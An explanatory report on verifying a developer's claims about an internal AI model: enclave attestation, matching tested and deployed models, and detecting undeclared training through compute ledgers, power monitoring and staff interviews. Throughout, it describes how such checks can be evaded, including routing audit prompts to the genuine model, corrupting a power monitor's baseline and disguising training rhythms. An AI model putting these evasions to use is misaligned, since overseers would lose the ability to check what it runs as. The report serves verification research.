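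An overseer can't assume that a developer testing its own model in its own building won't tamper with the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic tell each party to treat the others as potential attackers and assume an attacker controls everything outside the enclave. They also cite RAND's requirement that enclaves holding the most dangerous models resist physical attack. By Intel's and AMD's own accounts of what their products protect against, these enclaves don't meet that requirement without extra physical protection.

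Chip makers also leave it to the user's software to prevent some leaks. The TDXRay research found that a malicious host could infer secrets from how a protected machine uses memory. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that programs inside the enclave can prevent this by following Intel's guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* calls the techniques known, documented and out of scope. For the research model, either position would make the evaluator's protection depend partly on the developer's secret code.

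### How nuclear inspectors share a measuring device

Arms control specialists have long worked on a similar problem. Suppose a country agrees to dismantle some nuclear warheads, and an inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds one. Measuring the container's radiation could confirm this, but a detailed reading would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. An information barrier keeps the reading inside a closed device and shows only the agreed result, such as a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed such equipment between 1996 and 2002 but never put it into routine use.

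Both sides have to trust the device. The host country worries that it might record or transmit secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a pass every time. The two sides can design it together from simple parts, then build several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes others apart to look for tampering.

If there are ten copies of the device and the inspector uses one and dismantles another, the host's best chance of getting a rigged copy into use undetected is 28%, and it would have to rig five copies to get it. If the inspector dismantles four, the host's best chance falls to 11%. Both figures assume that the inspector always recognises a rigged device once it is open.

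Joint custody protects the devices between inspections. Each side puts its own lock and seal on the storage room, so neither can get in alone, and either would notice a broken seal. For the research model, the developer and the evaluator would both seal the server and watch it throughout the test. They would also need to know where it had been beforehand, because a key stolen from it last month could still produce valid attestations today.

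Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose similar arrangements between countries. A "mutually trusted data center" would let one country rerun another's declared computing jobs without leaking secrets. They also discuss a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check its work, perhaps inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They thought one version could be ready to fit to existing chips within about two years. But they call mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order" and warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states.

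AI hardware is much harder to authenticate than a radiation detector. A detector can use simple electronics that both sides understand, but an NVIDIA H100 has 80 billion transistors, and an inspector who took one apart would not learn everything it can do. A separate processor might be simple enough to inspect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests such an external processor as an alternative to an enclave built into the AI chip, partly because encryption inside the chip could slow it down too much. It also calls for more research on tamper-proofing to protect enclaves from people with unsupervised physical access.

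### Neutral hosts, seals and second vendors

Neutral hosting is the most direct defense against the physical attacks, since neither the developer nor the evaluator can then open the machine. But the host would attract thieves, because it might hold several companies' weights at once. Attestation also doesn't show where an enclave is, so the host would have to register each server's identity, and the parties would have to check that they were connected to a registered server.

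Tamper-evident seals could give similar protection inside the developer's own building. If an enclosure only records tampering, the evaluator would know to discard the test questions and the score, but couldn't recover a leaked question. An enclosure that destroys the chip's keys when it detects tampering could stop the leak, but a false alarm would ruin an expensive machine. Skilled attackers would need to test either kind before anyone relied on it.

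Rebuilding the software independently addresses many introduced risks, but not a flaw in the processor. It can also miss a problem in the build tools. If everyone downloads the same compromised compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run), they will all build the same compromised enclave and the hashes will match. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the parties to vet their build tools as well as the source code. Where an exact rebuild isn't possible, they suggest comparing the finished program with its source using analysis tools.

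Using several chip makers helps only if an attacker has to defeat every maker's protection. An ordinary AI enclave that combines an Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU can be weaker than either alone, because a failure in one may expose the data in both. If each maker's protection independently has a 5% chance of failing, there is a 9.75% chance that at least one fails and a 0.25% chance that both do.

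Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an attempt to reach the lower figure. Apple runs some of its users' AI requests on Google's cloud, with hardware from several companies. For components that could leak user data, its software attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware it uses, to guard against supply-chain tampering, and says it does not rely on enclaves alone. An AI evaluation could copy this design, but Apple can negotiate terms with Google that a small evaluator probably can't.

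The parties could instead run the research model's test twice, on different makers' chips in different buildings, and compare the scores. An attacker would then have to falsify both scores. But the developer would have to put its weights, and the evaluator its questions, in two enclaves, and a leak from either enclave would expose them.

### What would settle the dispute

A realistic attack exercise could answer much of the question of whether the hardware is reliable in practice. Organisers would set up an evaluation using a public model and invented questions, then give independent attackers every power a dishonest operator would have, including time alone with the machine. The attackers would try to read a question or change the score without failing the evaluator's checks. They would then repeat this on a sealed server under joint custody and on one at a neutral host. If they succeeded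 only on the unguarded machine, overseers could keep using current chips and spend their money on custody, but custody wouldn't be enough if attacks through software alone also succeeded.

Chip makers could resolve another part of the dispute by selling an enclave that they promise will resist physical attack, and then fixing any such flaws that researchers find. Even if an attack failed, the chip might still have a backdoor that the attackers missed. Critics who suspect the manufacturer would need either a way to authenticate the chips, as nuclear inspectors authenticate their detectors, or a method that doesn't depend on the manufacturer, such as zero-knowledge proofs.

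## Is the model that was tested the model the developer uses?

Even if nobody tampers with the chip, an enclave shows only how the model inside it performed on one occasion. Engineers work with the research model on other servers for months afterwards. A dishonest developer could submit a cautious model and deploy a stronger one, which a mathematical proof wouldn't prevent either. An honest developer could also end up using a different model from the one it tested, because engineers keep retraining, reconfiguring and speeding up their models.

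### What a hash of the weights detects

The simplest check is to hash the weights during the test and hash them again on the servers the engineers use. If the two hashes match, the weights are identical. The test score may still not apply to the system in use, because a model's behaviour also depends on the software around it.

| Difference | Example | Does comparing hashes reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
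| Other weights | The developer tests one model and gives its engineers another | Yes |
| Later fine-tuning | Engineers train the tested model further on the company's code | Yes, if the hash covers every file the training produced |
| Other instructions, tools or safeguards | The model gets permission to start training runs, or someone switches off a filter | No |
| Another serving set-up | Engineers store the weights less precisely to save memory, or change how the software picks words | Only if the stored weights change |

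A careless check can miss fine-tuning. One common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. If engineers keep these in a separate file, a hash of the original file would still match.

Problems can also arise when the weights haven't changed, and a hash of the weights won't detect them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that for weeks kept it from choosing the most likely next tokens. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

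If the developer's staff compute the hash, they can report the tested model's hash even if their servers are running a different model.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the model in an enclave both during the test and afterwards, so that the hardware signs the hash each time.

1. If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer first shrinks it by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. This happens in an enclave, which signs a statement linking the hash of the smaller version to the hash of the original.
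2. The developer and the evaluator run a double-blind test in a fresh enclave, which produces one overall result.
3. The enclave signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a public registry.
4. To put the model to use, the developer loads the weights into another enclave. This enclave fetches the statements from the registry, hashes the weights it has received and shuts down if the hashes differ.
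5. A user sends an encrypted prompt. The answer comes back with a signed statement covering the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the test result, and the user checks it against the registry.

Schnabl and colleagues assume a user who doubts the company and could take a bad answer to a regulator. But the research model's users work for the developer, so the overseer would have to collect and check the statements itself.

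The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, quantized to 4 bits per weight. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic replies. These enclaves have no GPU, so the model produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an unquantized copy on a GPU. The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its price table shows that this ratio is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU.

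Enclaves with GPUs slow a model down far less. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar model on a protected H100. Protection reduced the model's throughput by about 15% when it handled one request at a time, and by less than 3% when it handled 64.

The quantization step is a weaker point because the signed statement proves that the small version came from the large one, but not that they are equally capable. The prototype's quantized model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the GPU copy, though the two also differed in how much text they could take in. On a test of hacking skill, underestimating capability in this way would make the research model look safer than it is.

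### When the developer retrains the model

Under Attestable Audits, any change to the weights requires a new audit. A developer that updates its in-house model every week would need 52 audits a year. The overseer might accept a small update without a full audit if it could verify what the developer had done to the model.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced AFTUNE, a system that provides this kind of evidence to customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a secret model on their own data. AFTUNE treats the training as a grid of model layers by training steps and divides it into blocks of, for example, four layers by eight steps. The company trains on ordinary GPUs, stores the numbers that cross the edges of each block, and sends the customer hashes of those numbers as commitments.

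Afterwards the customer picks some blocks, and an enclave recalculates each one from its stored inputs and compares the results with the stored outputs, allowing for small rounding errors. One block's outputs are the next block's inputs, so the checks form a chain that starts from the customer's data and the published hash of the original model. The enclave needs to hold only one block at a time, and 16 gigabytes of memory was enough in the experiments.

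The company must send all its hashes before it learns which blocks the customer will check. Otherwise, it could cheat in the unchecked blocks. Jin and colleagues prefer to start checking only after training has finished, because early checks might reveal the customer's habits.

With blocks of four layers by eight steps, AFTUNE slowed the training of Llama-3.1-8B by 21% and stored 146 gigabytes of data for 2,048 training examples. The enclave took 48 seconds to check each block, so checking all 128 one after another would take about 1.7 hours, compared with 76 seconds for the training run itself.

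Sampling saves most of this time but, as with sampled proofs, works well only against widespread cheating. Jin and colleagues calculate that a customer who checks 5% of the blocks has a 99.3% chance of catching a company that skipped half the training. But a company that alters a tenth of the weights at a single step may affect only one block, and a customer who checks half the blocks would then have only a 50% chance of catching it.

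AFTUNE can also check a model's answers, but rounding errors in the common 16-bit number format are large enough to hide a malicious change. Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit numbers for this check, which would require a developer that normally runs its model in 16-bit to change its set-up.

For the research model, the developer would supply the training data as well as the computers. AFTUNE could show that the new version came from the tested one through the declared training, but the overseer would still have to find out what the model learned from the data. If the developer had trained it on examples of successful break-ins, the overseer would have reason to test it again, even with a perfect record of the training.

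### Telling models apart by their answers

If the developer won't run its in-house model in enclaves, an evaluator can look for signs of a substitute in the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the genuine model, and the same number from the service they want to check. They measure the similarity k of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. If y and y′ are answers from the genuine model, and z and z′ are answers from the service, the test estimates

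E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where E means the average. The result is close to zero if one model wrote everything, and larger if answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble the other source's answers.

Gao and colleagues set the test to wrongly flag a service running the model it claimed to run 5% of the time. The test detected quantization and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text) with a median success rate of 77.4%. It detected every swap between different models except for about a quarter of those between some members of the Llama family. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single round on 1,000 examples. When they tried the test on 31 commercial services in summer 2024, the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

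The method suits secret models because the evaluator needs only answers from the tested model, which it could collect during the enclave test. But the in-house system would have to answer the same prompts with the same instructions and settings, or the comparison might flag a harmless difference.

A dishonest developer could evade the test by using a different model for only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of answers came from a quantized model, the test did no better than chance. They also trained classifiers to tell models from their quantized versions by writing style, and these were right about half the time.

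*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for such mixtures. The test calculates how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, corrects for shifts that affect all the answers together, and counts the answers that still look unusually improbable. When a substitute model gave 10% of the answers to 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary services.

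In one comparison, the test never caught a 10% substitution. The substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. The most likely substitute for the research model is also closely related to it, such as a later checkpoint. The test requires the genuine weights, so for a secret model it would have to run in an enclave.

### Re-running the answers

An evaluator can get much stronger evidence by running a recorded prompt and answer through the tested model to check whether it would have produced that answer. The evaluator can't expect an exact match, because rounding differs between GPU runs. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

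Most models also choose tokens partly at random. In Token-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' main method, the developer and the evaluator use the same random seed, a number from which software generates all its random choices. For each possible token i, the evaluator calculates

ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, gᵢ is a random number generated from the seed, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance matters. The model should have chosen the token with the highest total. If the recorded answer has a different token, the evaluator measures how far its total fell short. A tiny shortfall is probably rounding noise, but many large ones suggest a different model or different settings. A hidden instruction should also cause mismatches, because the evaluator's copy would not have received it.

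In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished a 4-bit quantized model from the original almost perfectly with 300 tokens, while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000. It worked less well when the two sides used different GPUs. In that case, the basic version couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Karvonen and colleagues also describe Activation-DiFR, in which the developer records a compressed copy of some activations with each answer. It can detect 4-bit quantization from just two tokens, but it proves less, because a developer could write the answer with another model, then run the text through the tested model and record those activations. A company trying to save money would gain nothing from this, since it would still have to run the expensive model, but a company hiding a more capable model might accept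 the extra cost.

### How many answers to check

Suppose 1% of the answers the engineers receive come from an untested model, and a check always recognises one. The chance that 300 random checks all miss it is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. With 459 checks, the chance falls to 1%. The total number of answers hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million answers as for ten thousand. But if the share of substituted answers were 0.1%, 300 checks would miss the substitution 74% of the time, and the evaluator would need about 3,000 to get back to 5%.

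Real checks are imperfect. If each check detected the untested model only half the time, 300 checks would miss a 1% substitution about 22% of the time. If the checks also wrongly flagged 1% of genuine answers, an evaluator would expect three flags in 300 checks of an honest developer. Evaluators should therefore investigate a flag, for example by checking more answers from the same server, before accusing the developer.

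### Why the sample has to come from real work

This arithmetic holds only if the evaluator draws at random from the answers the engineers actually receive. The evaluator can't rely on its own prompts instead, because the developer can recognise them. Cai and colleagues describe a service that sends suspected audit questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The research model's developer could easily do the same, since it issued the evaluator's account. All 300 checks would then pass, even if the engineers never used the tested model.

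The developer also controls the real traffic and its logs, so it could delete or replace an untested model's answers before the evaluator looked. To apply AFTUNE's rule about timing, the developer could send the evaluator a hash of the complete log every hour, before the evaluator chooses which entries to check. The developer could then no longer rewrite an entry after learning that the evaluator had picked it, but it could still leave entries out before hashing the log.

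To look for missing log entries, the evaluator could pick pieces of code from the engineers' work that the model had written and ask for the matching entries. Embedded evaluators could do this more easily than remote ones. But if a team used a model that the company had never declared, the evaluator might not recognise that a model had written the code.

An enclave could re-run the selected answers and release only the number that failed, which would protect both the weights and the unpublished research in the logs.

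### What the developer would have to attest

A single test can't assure the overseer that the engineers are still using the tested model. For that, every server running the research model would have to keep producing signed statements covering:

- the weights, including any separate fine-tuning files;
- the software that runs the model, with its settings for precision and for choosing tokens;
- the model's standing instructions and safety filters;
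- the tools and permissions the model has, which other systems grant and would have to report;
- each answer, so that the engineers' software could reject any that lacked a valid signature.

The developer and the overseer would also have to agree in advance which changes invalidate the test result. New weights or permissions might require another test, while a routine software fix might require re-running only a few hundred answers.

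There appears to be no public example of a developer doing all this for a model its own staff use. Apple's and Google's attested services were built to protect users' requests, and the Gemini pilots covered individual tests of a model already on the market. Customers who want attestation can choose a company that offers it, but the research model has no outside customers, so its developer would probably attest its use continuously only if an overseer insisted.

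## Has the developer disclosed all its models and training runs?

If every declared server produced signed statements, the overseer would know which model ran on each. But the developer could run another model on a server it never declared. The overseer of the research model may therefore also want evidence that the developer's list of models and training runs is complete.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a country's nuclear declaration is correct by comparing the declared material with what its inspectors find. It also checks whether the declaration is complete by looking for material and sites that the country never mentioned. Looking for undeclared sites became a priority after 1991, when inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the declared facilities the agency had been visiting. Most methods for inspecting AI models, including enclaves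 and mathematical proofs, check only whether a declaration is correct.

### Why a proof can't show that a list is complete

A developer's list of models is complete if it includes every model the developer has. An honest developer with only the listed models and a dishonest one with an extra model can submit the same list, commitments and valid proofs. No calculation on that material can distinguish the two developers, however good the cryptography.

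The overseer needs to track a limited resource that every training run uses. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed tracking the work done by AI chips. If the overseer knows how many chips the developer has and what each one did, it can work out how much computing capacity was left for undeclared runs. A developer could then show that a forbidden run didn't happen, partly by proving which runs did.

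*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared work into two tasks. An inspector has to account for everything the known data centres did, and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The paper covers agreements between countries and uses of thousands of chips for several months, but an overseer of a single company faces the same two tasks.

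### A register of chips and sites

Scher and Thiergart describe a simple register that inspectors could start at once if they had access. The inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building.

Chips could also report their own location. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its private key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within about 100 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. But someone who extracted the key could reply from another machine, and researchers have already extracted attestation keys from server processors.

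Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the most advanced chips and distributed training could let many small sites work together as a large one. They suggest that overseers may need to monitor even fairly small data centres, such as one with 5,000 chips, since these could contribute to a large run.

Chips already in use are harder to track. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his plan required. Governments might be unable to upgrade these chips or even find them. Older chips matter less as faster ones replace them, but the more computing power remains untracked, the larger the training run a developer could hide from the overseer.

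A register for one company should be easier to build than one for a country. The overseer could ask chip sellers and cloud companies what they supplied to the developer, then compare their answers with the developer's list. This comparison would miss chips that a partner rented on the developer's behalf, unless the overseer could also see contracts and payments.

### A ledger of computing capacity

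Once the overseer has a total, it can match the developer's declared work against it. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. (*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* uses the term more narrowly, for signed measurements of the computing that goes into a training run.)

Suppose the research model's developer has 100,000 chips, each of which does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 30 days they can do

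100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations.

The developer lists its training runs, its experiments, the answers its models generated and the hours its chips were idle. If the overseer can verify 95% of the total, the unexplained 5% is about 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10²⁵). Over four months, the unexplained operations would be enough for a training run the size of GPT-4's.

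Better training methods make the gap more serious. Bucknall and colleagues cite a rate of halving every eight months for the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If that rate had held for four years, training a model as capable as GPT-4 would take 1/64 as much computing power, and one month's gap would be enough to train about 16 such models.

A 5% gap could easily arise without any missing records. If the chips' top speed is 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ is 40% of it. A developer could reach 40% on its declared work, claim to have reached only 38%, and use the remaining 5% of the chips' time for undeclared work. To detect this, the overseer would need to know how efficiently the developer's software could have run, and Baker and colleagues list estimating that efficiency as an unsolved problem.

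Privacy technology can help verify the entries in the ledger. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sets out a design in which a developer provides privacy-preserving verification of each workload. The developer then shows that no workload contributed to a training run above an agreed size, and that the workloads together add up to the capacity of its data centres. The overseer would learn this without seeing the workloads. But the capacity figure has to come from a count of the chips, and the technology is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the wider framework as still in an early design stage.

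The overseer could instead try to detect hidden computation from electricity use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much computation an operator could hide, given a power recording. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) cite this earlier paper of theirs in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and conclude that total energy use only weakly limits the amount of computation if the operator is trying to deceive the overseer. For example, if the overseer knew the energy needed per operation only to within 10%, it couldn't rule out a hidden run of about 10²⁵ operations.

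### Training transcripts and partial re-runs

A developer could also fill gaps in the ledger with training runs that never happened. Shavit's plan is meant to expose both invented and missing runs.

1. The software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, containing the training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints.
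3. The inspector picks chips at random and examines their snapshots.
4. For each snapshot, the developer supplies the transcript of the run that it came from. Both sides can use hashes so that the inspector doesn't see the contents.
5. The developer and the inspector securely re-run parts of the training to confirm that it would have produced the snapshot.

A snapshot that matches no transcript is evidence of an undeclared run. If such a run used 5,000 of the developer's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 59 chips would very likely include at least one of them. The method depends on trustworthy snapshots from every chip, and it would miss a run that fits between two snapshots.

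Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how to check a transcript. They start from one checkpoint, W₁, train on the declared data and compare their result, Ŵ, with the next declared checkpoint, W₂. Hardware noise prevents an exact match, so they calculate

‖Ŵ − W₂‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W₁‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖),

which is the distance between the two results as a share of the distance that training moved the weights. A small value supports the transcript.

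Checking every step this way would take as much computation as the original training, so a government that did it for every run would have to spend as much on computing as all the AI developers combined. Choi and colleagues therefore re-run only a few suspicious segments and use a test that needs less computation on the others. They found that a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen, and that the advantage is greatest at the next checkpoint. If the developer invented that checkpoint or skipped much of the data, the advantage will be missing or smaller than it should be.

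The developer might also invent a training history that gives the expected results when someone re-runs it. The developer could start from supposedly random weights that are already close to the final model, or add doctored data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues require the developer to commit in advance to a random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data.

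The checks developed by Choi and colleagues added as little as 1.3% to the computation in a training run. For a run the size of GPT-4's, that would keep 1,000 of the chips in the ledger busy for about eight days. However, the experiments used small language models, and Choi and colleagues say their methods are not provably robust. They developed these methods after other researchers had found ways to fool an earlier scheme called proof-of-learning. They also accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to a few items of data.

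Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for the research model, because the inspector in this protocol sees the weights and the training data. Choi and colleagues left hiding them to later work. AFTUNE partly addresses this by recalculating blocks of training inside an enclave, but its developers tested it only on fine-tuning.

A perfect transcript could show how many operations a declared run needed, but not whether the chips spent all of the hours declared in the ledger on those operations.

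### Recognising training from power use

Baker and colleagues want sensors outside the chip as an alternative to relying on the chip itself. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. The researchers could tell training from running a model and from work unrelated to AI with 97% accuracy. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights.

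Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that detection fell to between 48% and 88% when LoRA fine-tuning was mixed with other work to disguise it. A second test that looked for each update restored detection to at least 98%. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the chips' own readings instead of a probe. Kimpson reports that this method reached 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU but detected only 43% of one kind of disguised fine-tuning. The overseer would also have to trust readings from hardware that the developer controls.

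Kimpson's method, by contrast, needs no examples of cheating. He recorded the current that a single H200 drew while idle and while running a declared model, then flagged any current that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes in which he hid training among declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The original recording is the weak point. If it leaves out a kind of permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms, and the inspector will notice the mistake. But a developer that secretly trains a model while the inspector makes the recording can stop the monitor from detecting training, without causing any alarms. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level cut detection of one disguised run to zero.

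Large data centres would also produce more false alarms. At one every 8.8 hours per chip, 100,000 chips would produce more than eight million a month. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, and an inspector could ignore alarms that didn't occur on many chips at once. Still, nobody has shown that the method works beyond one chip running a small model.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham's method measures the power use of a whole data centre instead of individual chips. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again, about once a second. This makes the building's power use rise and fall in a rhythm. Their software follows the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down, and needs only two readings a second. In simulations it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate.

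An operator could hide the rhythm by greatly varying the amount of work between pauses. The most effective version hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but the meter still detected 87% of such runs within a day. In a small real experiment, a model trained with this variation needed 93% more computation to learn as much, so hiding a run this way would leave a larger gap in the ledger.

The evidence for the building-wide meter is weaker than these figures suggest, because all the power data was simulated. The researchers concede that some ordinary work has a similar rhythm, that a large enough battery could smooth out the signal, and that the method doesn't cover training in which the chips don't keep in step. Even the simulated data centres that counted as innocent used 10% of their peak power for small training and fine-tuning jobs, and the missing 5% of the ledger could pass for this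 background.

The method also suits a data centre that has promised not to train large models, which the developer of the research model has not done. The developer's meters would show training every day, and the overseer would still have to find out which run produced each rhythm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the difference between training a model and using one may become less helpful to regulators as models gain more of their ability from long computation during use.

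### Watching the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records everything entering or leaving a data centre. The device would make it harder to remove the results of a secret training run, though it wouldn't directly stop the run. It is less useful for an internal model, which never has to leave the building. The paper also suggests placing devices between the chips, where they could capture the numbers the chips exchange during training.

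Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the network instead. Groups of 128 chips could have fast connections within the group and very slow ones to the outside, fast enough to send text but too slow to take part in a large training run. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. A developer could accept such limits on machines that only run models, but it couldn't do its normal training on machines limited this way. At the ledger's speed, one group could still do about 1.3 × 10²³ operations in a month, more than enough to fine-tune a model.

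### Staff who know about an undeclared run

People may notice a training run that sensors miss, because someone has to reserve the chips, prepare the data, fix the run when it fails and use the finished model. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, and say that interviews also have plenty of precedent. But they expect developers and governments to be able to evade the chip-based methods until research makes substantial progress.

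How well interviews and whistleblower programmes work depends on how many people know about a run and how loyal they are. If 50 people know and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With three people, it is 6%. In practice their decisions wouldn't be independent, since a threat from management or a generous share scheme could keep all 50 quiet.

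Interviewers could look for undisclosed models without asking anyone to confess. They could ask twenty engineers separately which models they used last week, then compare the names with the developer's list. A name that isn't on the list gives the interviewer something to look up, though it may turn out to be a nickname for a listed model. Embedded evaluators are best placed to do this.

Governments can also use their intelligence agencies, the last of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues describe. Agencies may not need the developer's cooperation, but other parties would find it hard to check the agencies' reports.

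### Why fine-tunes and distilled models escape

The ledger works best for enormous runs, but a small amount of training can change a model in important ways. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens therefore takes

6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The developer's 100,000 chips could do that in about one second, and a single machine with eight of them would need less than four hours. A ledger with a 5% gap, or even a 0.001% gap, would not reveal it. But a fine-tune of that size might remove the research model's refusals or improve its skill at breaking into networks.

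Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, takes more computation but is also easy to disguise. Suppose a model with 70 billion weights generates a trillion tokens, and a model with 7 billion weights trains on them. Generating each token takes about two operations per weight. With training included, the total is about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, or 0.2% of the ledger. About three-quarters of that is generation, which would look like ordinary use of a declared model. The unexplained 5% of the ledger would be enough for 28 such projects.

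Shavit acknowledges that his plan doesn't cover small-scale training. He also points out that anyone who has the weights of a forbidden model can copy them without detection and run the copies on consumer hardware. A ledger might reveal that someone created the original, but not where the copies went.

### What counts as a separate model?

Before the overseer can check a list of models, it and the developer have to agree on what belongs in the list. A run that saves 500 checkpoints produces 500 sets of weights. If engineers then fine-tune each of the last ten in four ways, they have another 40. They may also compress some of these to save memory, or give the same weights different instructions and tools. A company with hundreds of researchers could have many thousands of variants, most of which nobody will use again.

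There appears to be no agreed definition of which models and training runs a complete disclosure should include. Shavit's and Choi's methods apply to training runs and treat checkpoints as stages of a run. This leaves fewer items to disclose, but people can still dispute where one run ends and another begins. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that new methods can blur the line between phases of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that people disagree about which computation should count for mixture-of-experts models.

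A developer could exploit this uncertainty without lying. If "model" means a system the company has named, the list might omit an unnamed checkpoint that engineers use every day. A list of every weights file would include that checkpoint, but the overseer might never find it among thousands of others.

### Does OpenAI's perplexity data help?

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of how well its models predict text, starting with GPT-3.5. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

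The chart gives outsiders some information about unreleased work because, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it includes OpenAI's next internal model. An overseer could also use the data to test a developer's account of a model's origins. If the developer said the research model was a fine-tuned version of a listed model, but it predicted unseen text much better than anything on the chart, the overseer would have reason to suspect an undeclared training run.

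But the chart is not a list of models or runs. OpenAI chose what to include and measured the scores itself, on its own private code. The scores also cover only pretraining, the first and usually longest phase, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. OpenAI says that reasoning in a chain of thought, which greatly increases what models can do, doesn't improve the score. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they are nearly three years apart. So an undeclared model whose abilities came from later training might not stand out.

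Other companies' figures are hard to compare because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided both problems by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, divided into the same tokens, and reported a score of 0.819. The score is useful evidence about that model, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft has others it hasn't disclosed.

OpenAI also proposes that developers agree not to exceed certain scores until they can monitor their models better. Under such an agreement, a company whose new model exceeded the limit would have a reason to leave it off the chart, so the agreement would need an independent check for missing models.

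### Which undeclared runs could someone detect today?

No current method would detect every undeclared training run. The chance of detecting one depends mainly on its size and on how much of the company the inspector can see.

| Undeclared run | Who might detect it now | Access they would need |
|---|---|---|
| A run on thousands of chips for months at a declared site | Inspectors or embedded evaluators | Chip counts, job schedules, power records and staff |
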